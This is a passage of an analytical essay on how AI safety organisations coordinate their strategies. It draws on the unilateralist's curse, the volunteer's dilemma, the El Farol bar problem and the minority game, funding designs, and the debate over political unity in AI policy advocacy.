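Spread thresholds work in the square-root example because each organisation moves only its own people, but some actions affect everyone as soon as one organisation takes them. Suppose ten organisations each know how to remove the safeguards from a widely used AI model, and each is deciding whether publishing the method would do more good than harm. With the thresholds used above, one organisation publishes when the case for publication reaches 19%, and the method is then permanently public even though the other nine still object.

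*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses this problem. The curse arises when several people who all want what is best for everyone could each take an action alone. The person who most overestimates the action's value then decides for the group. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, released some, thinking a few would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

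If each of *N* people independently has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the probability that at least one of them takes it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, an action has a true value of −1 and people's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each person has about a 16% chance of thinking the action is good. With four people, the chance that at least one takes it is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%.

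Independent judgement makes things worse here. If all ten people used the same estimate and threshold, they would all make the same mistake, but the chance of the action would stay at 16%. Differing errors help when the field is allocating staff, because the correct decisions partly make up for the mistaken ones, but nine people who correctly hold back from an irreversible release cannot make up for one who goes ahead.

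Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. They can share their evidence and try to agree, or they can leave the decision to the group, whatever they privately believe, for example by holding a vote. If the ten organisations held a majority vote, six would have to be in favour, so none would publish until the case for it reached 53%.

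Alternatively, everyone can raise their threshold. Each person asks how valuable the action is likely to be if nobody else favours it, because their decision matters only in that case. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the thresholds when the true values of possible actions average zero and vary about as much as people's errors do. A person alone should act on any estimate above zero, while two people should each act only on an estimate above 0.54, and four only on an estimate above 1.

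*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse is a problem for people who act on their first estimate, though people often discuss it as if it affected every group of independent actors. Those who allow for the others' judgement can avoid much of it, but this doesn't help much if one of the ten has never heard of the problem or doesn't know that the other nine exist.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* raises a more basic objection, that people acting alone have often done good, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede much of it. They accept that the world might not have been better if societies had always followed their principle. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people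 may remember the successes more easily than the failures. They also suggest that earlier societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse may have corrected an opposite bias.

AI safety may or may not have such a bias. Reputation and shared funding discourage organisations from departing from the majority, which suggests that a general rule of conformity could do harm. But a director who is afraid to keep an unfashionable research programme may still be willing to publish a striking result. The director has a much stronger reason to wait before publishing than before continuing the programme, because the programme can be closed later.

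The curse also applies, more mildly, to actions that people can undo. Bostrom and colleagues mention the cost of repairing mistakes and the possibility that people will repeatedly undo each other's actions. Two policy groups could spend years this way, one getting a legislature to adopt a rule and the other getting it repealed. An organisation that moves early into policy can therefore affect more than its own share of the field's effort, and the field may need to agree on some public actions even if its members choose their own research.

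When an initiative needs everyone's participation, the highest threshold instead determines when it starts. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a treaty that takes effect only once all its signatories have ratified it. If ten AI companies had the thresholds in the earlier example and would slow down only together, they would not begin until the case for a slowdown reached 81%. Spread thresholds would then delay a joint action that nine of the ten already supported. If the companies' readings also contained independent errors, the chance that at least one wrongly refused would grow with every company added.

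The highest threshold also determines whether anybody keeps working on an old approach. When the reading reaches 80%, nine of the ten organisations have left, but the tenth still has people who could notice a mistake. If all ten shared a threshold of 50%, the last team would have closed well before the reading reached 80%.

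## How a field could arrange for some organisations to wait

Thresholds can be spread across a field only if some organisations have high ones. An organisation that waits while others move to a popular strategy may lose grants, recruits and standing. If the popular strategy turns out to be wrong, the whole field benefits from the work that organisation continued. Each director may therefore agree that some organisations should wait but hope that others will do it.

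### Who stays behind

Suppose the organisations in a field all want at least one of them to keep the old strategy going. Each gains 10 units if any of them does, because they all care about the outcome, but an organisation that stays with it loses 2 units in grants and standing. An organisation that knew all the others were leaving would stay, for a net gain of 8 units, but one that knew another was staying would leave.

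If they don't talk to each other, each has to guess. When each of *N* organisations leaves with probability *m*, the chance that all the others leave is *m* to the power *N* − 1. Staying and leaving are equally attractive when

2 = 10 × *m*^(*N* − 1).

| Organisations | Chance that a given one stays | Chance that nobody stays |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 50 | 3% | 19% |

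Economists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Each organisation is less likely to stay in a larger field, because it relies more on the others to stay. The organisations could solve the problem by agreeing on who stays. But if staying cost 12 units instead of 2, no organisation would stay even if it knew that all the others were leaving, and a funder would have to pay one to do so.

### The El Farol bar

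People sometimes divide themselves up sensibly without agreeing to. Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, imagines 100 people who decide each week whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 of them go. They can't consult each other, and they know only how many people went in past weeks. Any forecast they all share will be wrong, because if everyone expects a quiet evening, everyone goes.

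In Arthur's computer experiments, each person had several forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and followed whichever had been most accurate. Average attendance always settled at 60. When too many people followed rules that predicted a crowd, they stayed at home, which made the rules that predicted a quiet evening more accurate. People kept changing rules, but on average about 40% of the rules in use predicted a crowd.

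The result depends on people having different rules. If they all expected last week's attendance to repeat, and 35 people had gone, all 100 would go this week. Next week everybody would expect a crowd and stay home, and the week after, all 100 would go again.

### The minority game

Challet and Zhang (1997), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, simplified Arthur's problem into the minority game. An odd number of players repeatedly choose between two sides, and those on the less popular side win. Each player remembers which side won the last few rounds and has a few strategies, each giving a choice for every possible recent history. With a memory of three rounds, there are eight histories and 2⁸ = 256 possible strategies. Players use whichever of their strategies would have won most often so far.

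On average each side attracts half the players, but the numbers can swing widely from round to round. Large swings mean few winners. With 1,001 players, the swings were smaller when players had longer memories. Players who often changed strategy generally won less. In one experiment, Challet and Zhang kept replacing the worst player with an exact copy of the best. Once the population consisted of copies, the swings became very large.

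Kets (2007), in *The minority game*, explains that the size of the swings depends on the ratio 2^*m*/*N*, where *m* is the number of rounds that players remember and *N* is the number of players. When this ratio is low, there are too few distinct strategies, so large groups use the same ones and the players do worse than if they had all tossed coins. According to *Minority Games* (2008), the variance in this range grows with the square of the number of players. If each player has two strategies, the swings are smallest at a ratio of about 0.34, which for 101 players means a memory of about five rounds.

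When players are crowded, they do better if they react more slowly, which Kets describes as "a brake against overreaction". Players who allow for their own effect on the result eventually settle into a stable, nearly even split. In experiments with people, groups usually get close to the right average division quickly, but large swings continue.

AI safety organisations resemble the crowded players because they read the same few indicators. Attendance at the bar corrects itself because people find out the same evening whether it was full, but AI safety organisations get feedback more slowly. Those competing for recruits or for meetings with legislators may notice crowding within months and look elsewhere. A laboratory that stays with an unpopular line of research may wait years for any sign that it was right to stay, so somebody has to give it another reason to do so.

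### Separate budgets for separate worldviews

A large funder can give some organisations a reason to wait by reserving money for strategies it considers less likely to be right. Karnofsky (2016), in *Worldview Diversification*, argued for something similar at Open Philanthropy, which he co-founded. A worldview here is a set of beliefs, such as how much animals matter compared with people, that determines which grants look best. Karnofsky wrote that the funder aimed to be neutral about risk, so his argument rested on uncertainty about which worldview was right rather than fear of failure.

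Good Ventures' *Worldview Diversification* adds that giving ten times as much money to one area might do only twice as much good. Returns would then diminish faster than under the square-root assumption, where ten times the effort achieves about three times as much. If that ratio held at every scale, a field that thought a new strategy 70% likely to be right should move 77% of its effort to it, rather than the 84% implied by the square-root assumption.

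Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* describes a plan that gives each worldview its own "bucket" of money and its own standards for grants. In an AI safety version, an agent foundations project would compete with other theoretical research rather than with the most promising policy campaign. The drawback is that the funder would knowingly pay for some work it would otherwise reject.

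The buckets last only as long as the people who control them want them to. Open Philanthropy wrote that the funders of Good Ventures would make the final decision on how to divide the money. If those funders became very confident in one forecast, they could shrink every bucket that depended on a different one. The published plans also divide money between causes, so they don't test dividing it between beliefs about AI.

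The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises the donor Jaan Tallinn on grants, comes closer. Its main funding round for 2026 has three tracks. The Main Track has six evaluators and $10–20 million, and the Freedom and Fairness tracks each have three evaluators and $2–4 million. All three tracks consider every eligible application, so a project that gets nothing from the Main Track can still get money from either of the others. The process takes six to eight months.

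This gives applicants three panels but only one donor. The panels also keep some of their members from year to year. The lists in *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* show that at least three of the six evaluators on the two smaller tracks in 2025 had served on the same track the year before. And because the tracks are about values, an evaluator who cares most about freedom and one who cares most about fairness may still have the same timelines. A mistake in those timelines would affect both.

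### Published switching criteria

An organisation can also announce in advance what would make it change strategy. 80,000 Hours partly did this in 2025 when it announced a plan to look for signs that its focus on AGI was wrong, but it gave no figures.

One reader suggested that 80,000 Hours make a firmer public commitment to return to its broader focus if investment in AI fell below a stated sum, or if models had not passed a stated benchmark by 2030. The reader thought this would reassure people who prioritised other causes that the change was reversible.

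The reader left the sum and the benchmark blank, and both would be hard to fill in. Investment can stay high for years after progress has slowed. The best models had reached the limit of METR's tasks by mid-2026, so a benchmark chosen in 2025 may be of little use by 2030. Writing the criteria takes a few days of staff time, but following them could commit an organisation to a decision that no longer makes sense. Nothing forces the organisation to follow them, although it would have to explain itself if it didn't.

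Published criteria could make correlated switching worse if many organisations named the same benchmark, because they would then all have the same threshold. The criteria help the field only if people use them to choose differently. A director who learns that eight of ten organisations will move at 50% can see that a ninth doing the same would add little, and a funder can see which organisations it could pay to wait.

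Experiments give mixed evidence about whether people use such information well. Kets describes minority games in which players changed sides less often when they could see every other player's choices, not just the totals. In a related game about whether to enter a market with limited room, information about other people's actions could lower average payoffs.

### Staggered reviews

If boards and funders reviewed strategies on different dates, a short-lived mistake would be less likely to affect every organisation. Suppose ten organisations each review their strategy once every two years, and a misleading result influences opinion for six months before someone corrects it. If the review dates are evenly spread, two or three organisations will decide during those six months. If all ten review in the same month, there is a 25% chance that all of them decide during that period and a 75% chance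 that none does. The average number affected is the same, but staggering the reviews prevents the whole field from moving at once.

Staggering delays correct changes as much as mistaken ones. After a year, only half the organisations would have responded to good evidence, which is a serious drawback if AGI may be three years away. Organisations would also probably abandon the schedule when it mattered most, because few boards would wait 18 months to discuss something as dramatic as ChatGPT's release.

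A less obvious problem is that staggered reviews can start informational cascades, because each organisation can see what earlier ones decided. Nobody in AI safety seems to have staggered reviews on purpose, though funders' different grant calendars may stagger them a little.

### Forecasts made before discussion

Directors could make a cascade less likely by writing down their own forecasts before they hear anyone else's. If nine directors each have private evidence that is right 70% of the time, the majority of their written forecasts will be wrong about 10% of the time. In the cascade described earlier, where directors saw only each other's decisions, the figure was 25%.

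This arrangement takes the least work, since each person spends a few hours on it and someone only has to collect the answers. Funders have used versions of it internally. In *Dividing Our Money Between Causes*, Good Ventures considered copying a procedure from the charity evaluator GiveWell, in which every interested staff member enters their own estimates, the staff discuss their differences, and someone records the medians and the main disagreements.

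Directors who write their forecasts privately will still share the errors of any METR report they have all read. A better forecast also doesn't keep anyone on the old strategy. If all nine directors follow the majority, they are right more often but still move together, so the field needs another way to decide who waits.

### A small team in reserve

A field can keep a few people working in an unpopular area so that it can expand the work if opinion changes. Suppose a full research programme needs 50 people, and keeping a team of five would let the field restart it two years sooner than if everyone had left. Keeping the team for five years uses 25 person-years, while a two-year delay would lose 100. Even if the team produces nothing useful in the meantime, it is worth keeping if there is more than a 25% chance that the field will want the programme back within those five years. If a team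 of two saved as much time, the chance would only need to be above 10%.

Such a team needs a funder and a laboratory or university to host it. The team can fail without closing. Its most ambitious members may leave for more active fields, and those who remain may lose touch with current AI systems and become unable to train anyone. A funder short of money might also cut the team first, because its benefits are far off.

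Good Ventures gave this reason for having staff who could work in many causes, pointing out that Karnofsky had changed his mind on three important issues and that this greatly affected which causes he found promising. The funder kept the ability to make grants in several areas, which is cheaper than supporting a research team in each. 80,000 Hours kept even less capacity to work on other causes when it left its articles on them online but stopped nearly all new research for those articles. Readers can still use the articles, but they will become less reliable with few people updating them.

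### When organisations should move together

None of these arrangements suits a project that succeeds only if nearly everyone joins. Suppose a bill will pass only if at least eight of ten policy groups support it, and each group has a 50% chance of deciding to support it. If they decide independently, the chance that eight or more will support it is 5.5%. If they discuss it and act as one, the chance is 50%. Correlation increases the risk of a majority failure, but it also makes success more likely when a project needs a large majority.

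Some technical projects have the same structure. If a system for verifying a slowdown needs 30 engineers and three laboratories have ten each, the laboratories must start together, because one that started alone would achieve very little.

Political openings can also close. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht argues that safety advocates succeeded in 2023 because politicians knew they didn't understand AI and were glad to meet experts. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met several prominent advocates, and his government then founded an AI safety institute and hosted an international summit. By 2025, Leicht writes, politicians believed they understood AI, and many in America associated safety with the previous administration. Organisations that had waited two years for better evidence would have found politicians much less willing to listen.

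This example supports having some organisations ready early more than it supports moving all of them. A fairly small number of advocates were enough to persuade Sunak, and a field whose organisations had different thresholds for switching would have had some people in policy by then. Openings can also return, as in 2026, when two members of Congress presented a draft federal law on advanced AI.

### Information, timing and roles

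Organisations can coordinate by sharing information, acting at the same time or dividing up the work. For example, ten organisations could share all their test results and support the same bill in the same month, while two of them continued theoretical research.

Sharing information makes everyone's judgement more accurate, but also spreads any flaw in the evidence. Acting at the same time can win a vote, but risks everyone making the same mistake. Dividing roles solves the volunteer's dilemma, because each organisation knows whether another is staying behind. Dividing roles works only if organisations trust each other to do their part, and if somebody notices when one stops.

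Organisations could also take turns at the unpopular work. Kets reports some evidence that small groups learn to take turns when choosing between roads, but considers it unlikely in large groups. The AI safety field may be small enough for this to work, though a research team can't change subjects as easily as a driver changes roads.

Sharing information is not enough to make organisations divide up roles. Someone who had tried to coordinate AI safety advocates in the United States said the effort had helped somewhat, but that groups with different funders, principles and interests would not spontaneously unite behind one task.

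### The dispute over political unity

In *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that American safety groups are already too united. He says they often act "in lockstep", so when one group's idea goes badly, politicians blame them all. His example is SB 1047, a Californian bill to regulate the most advanced AI models. Some groups took a large political risk on it, and most safety organisations suffered when it backfired. He attributes the similarity mainly to the movement's early days, when a few funders and training routes produced most of its organisations, which he thinks was a sensible strategy at the time.

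Leicht wants some groups to be openly Republican, others to work with trade unions, and others to specialise in a single danger such as cyberattacks. He would also separate campaigning from summarising the science, which many safety organisations now combine. Opponents can dismiss experts as partisans if they also campaign, and campaigners could be more provocative if they didn't risk embarrassing the researchers. He points to the climate movement, where some organisations with a distinct focus escaped the backlash against the protest group Extinction Rebellion.

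In *The Flood*, Leicht applies the argument to the draft federal law of 2026. The draft would have made the strictest state rules on advanced AI national and strengthened the government's AI testing centre. In return, it would have overridden many other state laws on AI. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and one ran advertisements against a sponsor. Leicht thinks they were betting that a better deal would come later, and that they needed a broad alliance whose members would never accept the loss of state laws. He liked the draft but admits it was probably never going to pass. He is more worried that other politicians will now be afraid to suggest compromises.

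Leicht also sets out the case for unity, though the groups themselves might put it differently. In this argument, Democrats will lead any regulation of technology, and no Democrat can win a majority against trade unions, child-safety groups, industry and public opinion at once. Funders should therefore support one strategy and one alliance that can win. Leicht replies that extra spending achieves little once a group has persuaded a few politicians, and that a single visible target makes it easy for opponents to raise money. In a New York primary, $19 million was not enough to elect a candidate who had championed AI safety, but this is weak evidence because his opponent had been the favourite from the start.

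Others see too little unity. A staff member at a European safety centre complained that the movement was highly uncoordinated, with everyone "pushing their own idea", and suggested that groups unite behind "red lines", meaning AI risks that governments would treat as unacceptable. The two complaints are compatible, and Leicht himself writes that the movement has no stable request to make of politicians. If both complaints are right, safety groups share the blame for each other's failures without forming the kind of coalition that passes laws.

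Groups could keep their separate alliances and still all support one narrow request, much as the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* did. In Leicht's view, to get 60 votes in the Senate, any AI bill will need advocates who can explain it to every kind of voter, and a single alliance would struggle to supply them. Funders would have to give up some control, because the experienced political staff they need will not take instructions on tactics.

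Political variety does not protect against backing the wrong law. A Republican group and a trade-union group that campaign for the same law are protected if either party loses an election, but if the law would not make AI safer, both are working for the wrong thing. Leicht warns that an agenda can "fail in the world even if it succeeds in Congress". To guard against this, some groups would have to campaign for different laws, and some researchers would have to keep working on methods that don't depend on any law passing.
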